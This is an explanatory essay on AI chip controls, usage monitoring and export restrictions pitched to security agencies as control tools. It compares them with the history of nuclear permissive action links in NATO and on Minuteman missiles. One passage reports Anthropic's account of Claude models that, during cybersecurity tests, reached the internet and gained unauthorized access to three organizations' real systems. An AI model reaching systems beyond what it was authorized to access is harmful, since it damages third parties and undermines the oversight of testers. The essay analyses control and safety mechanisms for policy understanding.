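# Pitching AI safety mechanisms to security agencies as tools for controlling other actors

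## What is being proposed, and how locks differ from safety devices

Some advocates of AI safety promote technical safeguards to security agencies as a way to control rival states that want the technology, allies that already have it, or employees who might misuse it. The agencies are defence, intelligence and export-control bodies, along with the legislative committees that can fund or mandate a mechanism. The advocates typically fear that an advanced AI system could do great harm without anyone intending it. They propose a device or rule that would limit who can run such systems, and describe it to the agency in terms of what it would stop others from doing. The usual precedent is the coded lock on US nuclear weapons. Its switch began as a safety device, and the president backed it as a way to keep custody of weapons stationed with allies.

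### A pitch for tracking chips

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. Its introductory course covers both loss of control and malicious use, and more than 700 researchers and public figures signed its statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, instead describes its purpose as promoting policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against national security threats.

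The Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require location verification for advanced AI chips, a way to check that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. The Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from September 2025, starts with the Chinese military. It cites a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because its chip software had powered Chinese simulations of hypersonic missiles. It then discusses the surveillance of Uyghurs and American chips in Russian equipment recovered from Ukraine. Next it covers the AI race, where the Fund credits the United States with 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China with 15%, and then smuggling, with an estimated 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion reaching China in 2024. The conclusion begins with "America's AI advantage depends on controlling our chips."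 When the Action Fund endorsed the bill in March 2026, it called smuggling one of the most urgent gaps in national security.

The Action Fund's case for the bill draws on threats that involve a human opponent, not on AI systems that malfunction or pursue aims nobody gave them. The Center has not hidden its concern about such systems, however. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with a former Google chief executive and the founder of a data-labelling company. The paper treats rival states, rogue actors and loss of control as three threats to manage together, and suggests chips that report their location, need a licence, or lock remotely like a lost phone.

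### Mechanisms and targets

Location verification is one of several chip controls. Engineers call controls built into a chip or its firmware hardware-enabled mechanisms, and these report on, limit or prove something about the chip's use. An iPhone contains one that stops the owner from installing unauthorized applications. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes three versions for data-centre chips. In a location check, a server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. A bandwidth cap limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer cannot join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. An offline licence runs down as the chip works, like credit on a prepaid phone, and the chip slows or stops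 when the licence runs out.

Usage monitoring means checking who uses a model or rented computing power, and for what, much as banks watch card payments for fraud. The AI developer Anthropic monitors use of its Claude models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company cut off between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, influence campaigns and cyberattacks. It says the company passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. The Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* proposes that providers of advanced models file "know-your-customer" reports, a practice familiar from banking.

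An access restriction is a rule about who may use a model, or for which purposes, much as a pharmacist may dispense certain drugs only with a prescription. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and soon lifted them. The policy institute CEPA considered the controls irrelevant to the cyber risk that had prompted them, and thought the doubts they had raised about the United States as a partner were justified.

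Agencies can use any of these mechanisms to control adversaries, allies or insiders. In a household, the adversary is a burglar kept out by the front-door lock, the ally is a friend who borrows the car on the understanding that it stays in the country, and the insider is a cleaner with a key. With AI, the adversary might be a foreign army buying smuggled chips, and the ally a friendly government whose data centres run on American chips. An insider is anyone with legitimate access who might misuse it, such as an engineer able to copy a model or an AI agent working on a laboratory's own computers.

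A mechanism aimed at one of these targets often affects another. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. A tracker meant to catch that smuggler has to be on chips sold to honest Malaysian buyers too.

### Who is using it, and what can it do

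The choice of target involves a distinction that nuclear weapons engineers have long made between use control and safety. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping US warheads safe and under control, defines use control as the measures that allow authorized use of a weapon and protect against deliberate unauthorized use. The best-known is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Safety, in the same chapter, concerns the chance of a nuclear detonation through accidents, errors or acts of nature. The official definition of safety also includes "unauthorized actions", so the categories overlap even as defined. Insiders speak of an "always/never" rule, under which a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. A lock meets only part of the second requirement, by helping to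 prevent unauthorized use.

Designers of use controls ask whether the user is authorized, while designers of accident-prevention measures ask whether the system could cause unintended harm even if the user is authorized.

In practice, locks often differ from safety devices in relying on a secret. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This catches accidental errors, but an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a key only she and Bob hold.

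Nuclear weapons contain both kinds of device. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes a component that blocks detonation until it receives a 24-bit signal, chosen because no conceivable accident is likely to produce it. Bellovin calls this "a safety system, not a security system". The signal pattern is unclassified, and publishing it doesn't weaken the component, which only has to withstand accidents such as fire and lightning. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock, and its code is useless once the wrong person has it. Every lock therefore needs a key holder, someone who can open, close or change it, while a safety device does not.

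A single device can also provide both use control and safety. In a car, a remote cut-off that lets the police halt a stolen vehicle is a use control, and it does not help an owner whose brakes fail. An airbag is a safety device, and it protects a thief as readily as the owner. The ignition key does both jobs, because without it neither a thief nor a four-year-old in the driver's seat can start the car. A tracking device does neither by itself. It may deter a thief or help the owner recover the car, but it does not stop anyone from starting the car or prevent a crash. Some nuclear components resemble the ignition key. The Department of Defense credits one sensor with "providing both safety and control" because it holds the arming circuit back until the weapon has gone through the motions of a real launch or release, which a storeroom fire or a thief tampering with the weapon is unlikely to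 reproduce.

Location verification for AI chips resembles the car tracker. The Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answered critics who feared spyware by stressing that the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". That limit addresses the privacy concern, but it also means that a chip that never leaves its approved data centre will pass the check, whatever model it is training.

Recent accidents show that AI systems can do serious harm even when every user is authorized. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but according to Anthropic, a misconfiguration had left them connected. The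 tests were authorized, so a check on who was using the models would have found nothing wrong. Properly isolating the test environment would have kept the models from reaching those systems.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes chips that slow AI workloads on command, argues that export controls and licensing are based on the assumption that the threat is unauthorized misuse, and that they fail once the AI's intent diverges from its user's. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

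Writers differ on where safety ends and security begins. Lin and colleagues sort risks by intent, with misaligned objectives under safety and deliberate attacks under security, but they note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a large expert review, also counts malicious use under safety. In that broader sense, calling chip tracking "AI safety" is normal usage. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, distinguishes the two more by who sets the standard than by intent. Engineers measure safety against the risk that a society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the owner writes. Singhal writes that a gun is secure in a safe that only its owner can open, but that a society's safety from guns depends on the law, training and norms that govern the people who hold them. Singhal grants that a restriction can still lower real risk. It then contributes to safety without establishing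 it, which seems the fairest description of most mechanisms that advocates take to security agencies.

### Why advocates speak of control

Security agencies have money and legal powers that few other buyers can match. CNAS looked to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and to a Defense Department microelectronics programme as possible funders of work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. The legal powers are already partly in place. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and said it could exempt chips with such features from some restrictions. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bureau is so short of staff and funds that stopping smugglers has proved almost impossible. That shortage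 gives the bureau its own reason to want chips that report their location.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a theory from political science that once an audience accepts something as a security issue, whoever made the claim gains the legitimacy to respond with extraordinary means, whether or not the danger is as great as they said. In *Locked Down*, Leicht is uneasy about government control of AI but finds the security case too persuasive to officials to oppose directly, and concludes that "good advocacy is securitisation-compatible".

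The label also attracts votes. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). By November 2026 negotiators were discussing it as part of the annual defence bill, which practically always passes, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out. In early December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Backers of such measures can have different reasons for wanting them. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* lists researchers worried about existential risk, China hawks and protectionists among the supporters of export controls.

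The control framing may lead an agency to pay for the part of a mechanism that restrains other people and leave out whatever would prevent accidents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that national security arguments can change how institutions frame risk.

Whether that happens depends on the case, and five questions help to tell.

1. Who pitched the mechanism, and how? The inventor, the advocate and the official who signs the order may each describe the same device differently.
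2. What did anyone actually build? The Action Fund's list of priorities includes chips that become unusable in unauthorized countries, whereas the bill it endorsed asks only for evidence of where a chip is.
3. Whom did it bind? Bellovin lists four groups that the nuclear lock guards against: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were "the original motivation".
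4. Who held the key? It may be a code, a signing key, a licence or an account permission, and the holder may be a government, a company or the user. Under the chip tracking that the Action Fund favours, companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering.
5. Which accidents would have passed it? These are the harms that would have happened with every lock working and every user authorized. Anthropic's three incidents are of this kind, and so is a fire aboard a bomber whose crew has done nothing wrong.

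## Locks on nuclear weapons in NATO, 1960 to 1964

During the 1950s the United States placed nuclear weapons in Western Europe to deter a Soviet invasion, and it intended other NATO members to deliver many of them. West Germany and Italy agreed readily. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, they did not even ask when or how the weapons might be used. American law barred the United States from giving an ally a complete weapon, so American soldiers kept custody of the bombs and warheads while allied crews flew the aircraft and manned the missiles. By 1960 some members of Congress doubted that this custody was effective. Weapons engineers offered them a coded switch, which became the first permissive action link.

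### A switch for demolition charges

Early proposals for locks covered accidents as well as misuse. Fred Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), written at RAND, a think tank then working for the Air Force, proposed locks on the weapons themselves. It also recommended wider use of environmental sensors, which respond to the motions of a real launch or release. Iklé later recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single person with access, perhaps an airman, could have set one off.

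Engineers were already fitting nuclear weapons with sensors. Sandia Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968) describes an acceleration-sensing switch in the warhead of the Jupiter, a ballistic missile that the United States based in Italy and Turkey. The switch closed only after an acceleration of 3 to 10 times gravity had added up to ten g-seconds, a change of speed of roughly 350 kilometres an hour. A missile in flight easily exceeds that, while a warhead falling off a crane stays far below it. The Defense Department had asked for the switch in 1958 to guard against accident and sabotage.

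Sensors that detected a launch or fall could not protect an atomic demolition munition, because soldiers would carry it to its target and leave it there. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the coded switch to this problem. Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque, designed the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Donald Wilkes, an engineer there, invented an electromechanical switch that sat inside the weapon's case and closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside, which replaced the launch as the signal. Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer who reconstructed the history from documents and colleagues' memories, calls the series "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense". Keeping the series secret was enough to turn the switch into a lock.

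### The sentry and the committee

In 1960 two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, gave a routine briefing on electrical safety components to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory. That November and December Agnew toured NATO bases as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was already suspicious, as its staff director, James Ramey, explained in a 1960 paper, *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. The paper recounts that Defense Department witnesses told Congress in 1958 that American custodians would keep nuclear components separate from the allied aircraft or missiles that were to carry them. The department then adopted a "2 key" arrangement, which put American warheads on foreign-owned Thor and Jupiter missiles and gave an American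 officer one of the keys. The committee was officially told of this only after it asked. Ramey thought that the United States had joint custody of those warheads at most, and worried that officials were covering the change with legal "fictions". He listed five subjects that the staff was about to study, with custody first and responsibility for weapon safety fourth.

Allied fighter-bombers stood on Quick Reaction Alert at their bases, loaded with American nuclear bombs and with crews ready to go in five minutes. In Palevsky's *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (2007), an oral history recorded in 2005, Agnew recalled that the only American guard at one base was a soldier of eighteen or nineteen with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do, and whether he would shoot, if four pilots got into their aircraft and started to "do something". Agnew thought the arrangement ridiculous, and when he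 returned home he wrote a report proposing an electronic lock inside the weapon.

The idea suited the committee because a lock would let an ally hold a weapon without being able to use it. Chet Holifield, the chairman, said at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American custody on the alert bases had been "just a token custody". He feared spies, saboteurs and "a Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. If Americans had kept the master control of the lock, rebellious colonels who seized a weapon could not readily have fired it. France worried the committee most. Holifield had just read that machine-gun bullets had hit Charles de Gaulle's car, one passing within inches of his head.

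Agnew and the committee meant what they said about control. The committee had been complaining about custody before the trip, and Agnew was proposing a solution to a custody problem he had seen. He was also concerned about the safety of the Mark 7, the bomb on the alert aircraft, and went to Cotter partly for that reason, since Cotter had been the bomb's project engineer. The switch changed purpose when Agnew noticed a second use for it. The PAL is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears for advocates who mainly fear accidents but describe their mechanism to an agency as a means of control.

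The demonstration in Washington went badly, although the committee did not know it. Agnew and Cotter brought a rough prototype and had rehearsed a routine in which Agnew would give an instruction and predict the colour of the light that would come on when Cotter operated the device. When the wrong light came on, Agnew stopped predicting and waited to see each colour before explaining what it meant. Later demonstrations were more polished. Smith and Cotter carried about 25 pounds of locks, control boxes and batteries on passenger flights from Albuquerque to brief one agency after another. To operate an early version, a two-man team ran a cable from a decoder to the weapon and dialled in a four-digit code that they shared between them.

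### "You don't trust us"

Agnew remembered two objections from the military, that the lock showed distrust and that the code might never arrive. To the second, he replied that a crew without the code was not supposed to go, and that waiting for a code was no different from waiting for an order.

Sending a code with the order to fire adds little burden if crews will wait for the order anyway, but not everyone believed that they would. In July 1961 John Pender, a State Department lawyer, read a paper on the control of nuclear weapons in the field by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. He was alarmed by the impression it gave that units would fire "when and how they see fit" in a conflict, without waiting for the president, according to a National Security Archive summary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. A lock would have limited what such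 units could do, as well as enforcing the existing rules.

The worry about communications was reasonable too. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee that communications links would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that American troops might be unable to use their own weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield agreed. He had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. A military task force had warned in 1961 that the enemy might destroy weapons in Europe before anyone could authorize their use. A lock with a distant key holder makes that problem worse unless communications also improve.

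The services also won a change of name, insisting during the official studies of 1961 and 1962 that Sandia's "Prescribed Action Link" become the "Permissive Action Link". Bellovin gives the original word as "Prohibited". Either older name suggests a higher authority telling soldiers what to do, whereas "permissive" suggests one letting them act. Stevens treats the change as reflecting the quarrel between civilians and the military over control of the weapons. The hardware stayed the same, and Holifield was still using the old name in August 1962.

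### Whether the weapons needed hardware

The armed services and the Defense Department ran three secret studies of the problem in 1961 and early 1962. According to Stevens, some concluded that security measures would be enough without hardware. Such measures, which could include better guards and procedures, had some effect. By September 1962 the Joint Committee reported "great improvement" on the bases, including checks on the background and emotional stability of the Americans who looked after the weapons. These checks did not address the risk of a government or an army turning against its ally.

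Marvin Stern, a Defense Department research official who chaired the first study, was still concerned with accidents. He thought an accidental detonation had a "finite probability" and proposed mechanical or electronic interlocks to keep weapons from triggering. The Joint Chiefs replied, in Pender's paraphrase, that "all is well". Pender thought the locks might not settle the argument with the Joint Committee over custody because they would not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, although they would probably remove the main motive for doing so.

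Accidents were barely part of the argument by that autumn. General Earle Partridge led a second study during the Berlin crisis, at President Kennedy's request. Secretary of State Dean Rusk summarized the findings for Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (1961). Partridge's group considered the safeguards adequate against accidental detonation and against seizure of weapons meant for American forces. It asked for tighter custody of weapons meant for allies, and for priority in developing the "permissive link".

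The laboratories had meanwhile gone ahead with two different locks. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited them and reported in Taylor (1962), *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*. Sandia had a simple combination device, nearly ready for the Jupiters, that would provide two to four hours of delay against an intruder able to take the warhead apart, but no protection against tampering or sabotage. The Livermore laboratory in California wanted a lock that would also protect against seizure by an ally, sabotage and the theft of a complete weapon. This lock would take several years to develop, could not be fitted to existing weapons, and needed a special communications network to deliver the codes. Taylor complained that the scientists had "set their own objectives". They needed someone to tell them which weapons to protect, how well, and where in the chain of command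 to keep the code.

### Wiesner's objectives

Kennedy asked the White House science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a review of the options. Wiesner's memo of 29 May 1962 forms part of the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order that Kennedy signed a week later. It lists four things that a lock might achieve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop an individual "psychotic" from using a weapon.
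2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon unusable by an organized group or foreign power that has seized it.

Every purpose on the list involves a person who means to use the weapon. Iklé and Stern had also considered accidental detonation, but the document that persuaded the president to pay for locks did not list preventing it as a purpose.

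The objectives call for different locks and constrain different people. An ordinary combination lock may be enough to stop one disturbed soldier, provided that someone else, such as the officer in charge of the site, knows the combination. Because a disturbed soldier could belong to any army, every weapon needs a lock. Wiesner thought existing precautions had already achieved the objective of stopping such a soldier, at least in part.

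For legal control, an American must hold the number that opens the lock, and only weapons assigned to allied forces need locks. The third objective also covers American units, whose own commander may be tempted to fire. A higher headquarters therefore has to keep the number and have a reliable way to send it.

If a foreign army captures the weapon, secrecy only delays it. The captors have tools and may have days to work, and Sandia's lock would delay a skilled intruder for a few hours. Wiesner wrote that nobody could fully achieve the fourth objective without a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock.

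Wiesner did not choose among the objectives. In the memo, he asked how quickly the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, could install the best equipment available. The Commission priced five programmes, and the White House papers give the cost and completion date of each.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert, four per squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
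| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV, plus US weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

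The first three options apply only to allies, so they could serve the legal objective but could not restrain an American unit. Option I is close to what Agnew saw on the runway. Options IV and V add the American forces. More than half of the final cost, $13.2 million of $23.4 million, would go on weapons that Americans were to fire.

### Kennedy's choice

Kennedy chose Option V. The order of 6 June 1962 covered all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands. Bellovin is right that distrust of allies was the original motive, but the order covered weapons for American forces as well as allied ones.

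The committee that had promoted the lock thought this went too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that members had never meant it for American ships or for weapons "completely in our own hands", where it might only cause delay. They wanted it used "in a discriminatory way", against saboteurs and spies, and "not from the standpoint of the fail safe type of thing". Lemnitzer also accepted the lock for weapons that foreigners might get hold of, but was wary of using it elsewhere.

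Kennedy's order gives no reason for including American forces. Wiesner's third objective suggests one, since a frightened American commander could start a nuclear war just as an allied commander could. Diplomacy may have been another. Holifield complained that officials from the White House, Defense and State kept invoking a principle of "uniformity" within NATO. They had recently withheld two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons from allied alert forces, and had then removed them from American alert units as well. Locks on everyone's weapons would have been easier to explain to the West German and Italian governments than locks on only the weapons assigned to their forces. Kennedy's order told the secretary of defense to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to allies and others to Americans. The order did not cover strategic missiles based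 in the United States, and the military resisted locks on those missiles for longer.

Protection varied by weapon. Longer-range missiles and most bombs were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not be fitted with one, so engineers would cover a socket with a mechanical combination lock, and the weapon would work only after someone opened the lock and inserted an arming plug. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and the eight-inch artillery shell, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a weapon for front-line troops, got none of these devices because it was too small and might be too far forward.

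Sandia had a head start on the Jupiter lock because the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for it on 24 April, six weeks before Kennedy's order. Sandia released the design on 25 September and converted two warheads within four days. It saved time by making parts from development drawings instead of production ones. The lock added 12 pounds to the warhead and removed some redundancy. In the earlier version, cross-connections between two arming channels guarded against a faulty sensor switch. The new version lacked them, so any switch failure would disable a channel. Wiesner's assurance to Kennedy that the locks would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability was therefore slightly too optimistic for the Jupiter.

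The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the NATO programme ahead of competing work. But the batteries that powered the locks began to fail, and some officers resented civilians for forcing unreliable equipment on them. Sandia sent engineers to Europe to fix the faults. In July 1964, a month before Wiesner's target date, the Defense Department wrote to the White House about modified installation, according to the *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb, an archive of papers on presidential control of nuclear weapons. Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and that half of all PALs in 1981 were mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had accepted as a stopgap.

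### A code that could go back to the field

Wiesner also reassured the president that the locks need not slow anyone down. Commanders at any level could hold the numbers that opened them. The government could release the numbers to the American custodian with the unit in the field "if circumstances demand". This would restore the readiness, and the degree of control, that existed before the locks.

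This made the order easier to accept, but it also left much of the lock's effect dependent on who would hold the combination, which nobody had yet decided. If the custodian has it, the lock still helps against a lone intruder and against allied pilots who run for their aircraft, because the young sentry no longer has to shoot them. It does less against colonels who can threaten the custodian, and nothing against a custodian who joins in. If headquarters holds the combination, the same lock restrains all of them. Rusk had described this stricter arrangement to Kennedy in 1961, with custodians learning the combination only when somebody authorized firing. Cotter and Smith later went to Europe to help officers devise a system for releasing codes on the president's authority. However, the locks priced in the memo could be used under either arrangement, and the weaker one could return in a crisis,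 when Wiesner's third objective mattered most.

### Locks and wider deployment

Agnew recalled that John D. Stevenson, an Air Force major general who specialized in tactical forces, liked the lock immediately because it would let commanders spread their weapons out. Stevenson said that he had to keep weapons without locks "under lock and key", but that locks would let units disperse without their commander worrying about "somebody using them". Bellovin says that the generals as a group came to accept locks because they could then put nuclear weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

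Stevenson's reason fits the equipment of 1962 better than the other generals' reason does. Locks of that period could deter unauthorized use by the units holding the weapons, as Wiesner claimed, but he said they could not fully protect the weapons after capture.

The White House also tied deployment to locks. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were so worried about security that they stopped dispersing weapons to NATO allies until plans for permissive action links were under way. Wiesner's programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett in October 1961, when a letter that Rusk had drafted for Kennedy asked whether the need to keep weapons away from front-line units should affect deployment of the Davy Crockett to NATO forces, "at least before the permissive link is available".

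Whether such a lock lowers total risk depends on what would have happened without it. It was a clear improvement for the bombs already under allied aircraft in 1960, guarded by one soldier. Its effect is harder to judge for the additional weapons sent to Europe after the halt ended, because a lock makes each weapon less likely to be misused, but every new weapon adds a risk of accident.

An invented example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose each weapon carries one unit of risk a year from unauthorized use and one from accidents, and a lock removes 90% of the risk from unauthorized use. The risk per weapon falls from 2 units to 1.1, so total risk falls as long as the number of weapons grows by less than about 80%. If accidents are three times as likely as unauthorized use, the risk per weapon falls only from 4 units to 3.1, and a 30% increase in the number of weapons roughly cancels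 the gain. Moving weapons around and keeping them in the field probably also raise the accident rate.

Stevenson could have answered that dispersal also makes war less likely. Keeping weapons at a few storage sites encourages a surprise attack, and their owners may feel pressure to use them before losing them. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, worried that units at the front would feel the same pressure and might fire to avoid being overrun. A lock would stop such a unit from firing if the code was kept elsewhere. These are good arguments for locking weapons that will be deployed near the front anyway, but weaker arguments for deploying more of them there.

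Wiesner's memo gave the cost of the locks to the nearest $100,000 but no estimate of how many extra weapons they would make acceptable, or how many more accidents might follow. While a weapon stayed locked, the open switch was one more obstacle to an accidental nuclear explosion, though Sandia kept locks and safety devices separate and did not rely on either to do the other's job. A lock could not stop an aircraft carrying a bomb from catching fire on the runway, or stop the fire from setting off the bomb's conventional explosives. The locks helped end Kennedy's halt on deployments, which had limited the number of bombs exposed to that danger.

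## Who accepted locks on their own weapons

The locks in Europe mostly restrained people other than the officials who ordered them. Long-range missiles in the United States and aboard American submarines had no foreign custodians, so locks on them could restrain only American crews and commanders. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover missiles based in the United States. The Air Force put a working lock on its missiles about fifteen years after the order, and the Navy did so after about thirty-five.

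### Minuteman and the eight zeros

The Minuteman was the main American land-based missile, fired from an underground silo by a crew in a separate control centre. The first became operational during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the force grew to 1,000. Ten months after the crisis, officials had still not decided whether to lock the missiles. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a US Department of Defense memo dated 10 August, put off the decision until they had considered a feasibility report.

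Accounts differ on who then asked for locks. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense until 1968, remembered seeing to the locks himself. Admiral Holland, a former director of nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, gave another version in a letter to the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*. As he understood it, Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, chose the locks without outside pressure because it was cutting launch crews from four people to two.

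The lock acted on the missile's launch system, whereas the European locks were inside the weapon or on its casing. A panel in the control centre had eight numbered thumbwheels and a switch. The missile would not respond to a launch command until the crew used the panel to send it an enabling signal.

Bruce Blair worked with that panel. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and for part of that time was launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the locks to all zeros, because it worried more about a lock delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. His checklist told the crew to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero.

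Blair had asked McNamara about the locks a month earlier. McNamara called them essential to central control and to preventing unauthorized launch. When Blair told him about the zeros, he replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?" Blair's account is the only record of the exchange, and it is evidence of what McNamara believed in 2004, not of what the Air Force had told him forty years earlier.

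The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quoted the reply that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with two editions of the Air Force's technical manual and an official history.

The 1973 edition of the manual shows the panel with every wheel at zero and says to leave the wheels there "under normal conditions". A nuclear war is not normal conditions, so that wording alone would not refute the Air Force. But the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a code. A crew member turned the switch 45 degrees, and the panel passed a "secure code" to the equipment that signalled the missile. Strategic Air Command replaced the panels in 1977, and the March 1978 edition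 adds a step in which the crew dials in an unlock code before turning the switch.

Strategic Air Command's own historians wrote that the command had to remove the enabling code from each control centre to end the centre's "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive only with the order to fire.

These documents show that until 1977 a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, so the lock could not stop the crew or anyone who captured the control centre.

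The documents don't establish whether eight zeros was "the code". The panel may have stored a different number, which the switch released with the wheels set to zero. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true, but it would still have misled a committee that wanted to know whether the lock had worked. Blair maintained that the missiles would not accept a launch command without the zeros. The documents also don't show who chose that setting or when.

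Popular accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Nextgov said the alleged practice lasted from 1962 to 1977, and Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) presents the zeros as Strategic Air Command's response to Kennedy's order. The August 1963 memo is hard to reconcile with either account, because the department was then still deciding whether Minuteman should have locks. The same article quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, who thought Blair was right about the broader history. Lewis said that Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards because it feared they would make weapons harder to use in a conflict.

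Even with a useless lock, one officer could not start a war alone. A safety rule required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near the controls, and the Air Force told Congress that a launch requires commands from two separate control centres. But those precautions depended on the crews' behaviour, and Blair wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, which violated the two-person rule.

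### Why the lock began to work in 1977

After leaving the Air Force, Blair lobbied for real codes, first by letter and then through members of Congress. He argued that terrorists might seize a control centre, and made the case publicly in a 1977 article with Garry Brewer. In his 2004 column, Blair describes that article and then writes, "The locks were activated in 1977", which suggests the campaign succeeded.

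According to the official history that he cited in 2015, Strategic Air Command accepted the locks to save money by employing fewer crews, under a programme called Rivet Save. Each crew would be on alert more often, so the command decided to let one member sleep during a shift. This relaxed the two-person rule, and a code from outside would compensate. Blair's campaign may have helped, but the history's explanation does not depend on it.

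General Stevenson had similarly welcomed locks in Europe because they would let him spread his weapons out. In both cases, officers accepted a restraint on their own forces when it let them relax one they found more burdensome.

Minuteman shows that counting installed locks is a poor way to measure success, which matters to anyone who cites the nuclear lock as a precedent. By that count, the missiles were locked in 1973, but the command that the lock was supposed to restrain also held the codes and could neutralize the lock without removing any hardware. Today the codes come from the National Security Agency, the government's code-making and eavesdropping service, and US Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Crews no longer have the code they would need to launch without orders.

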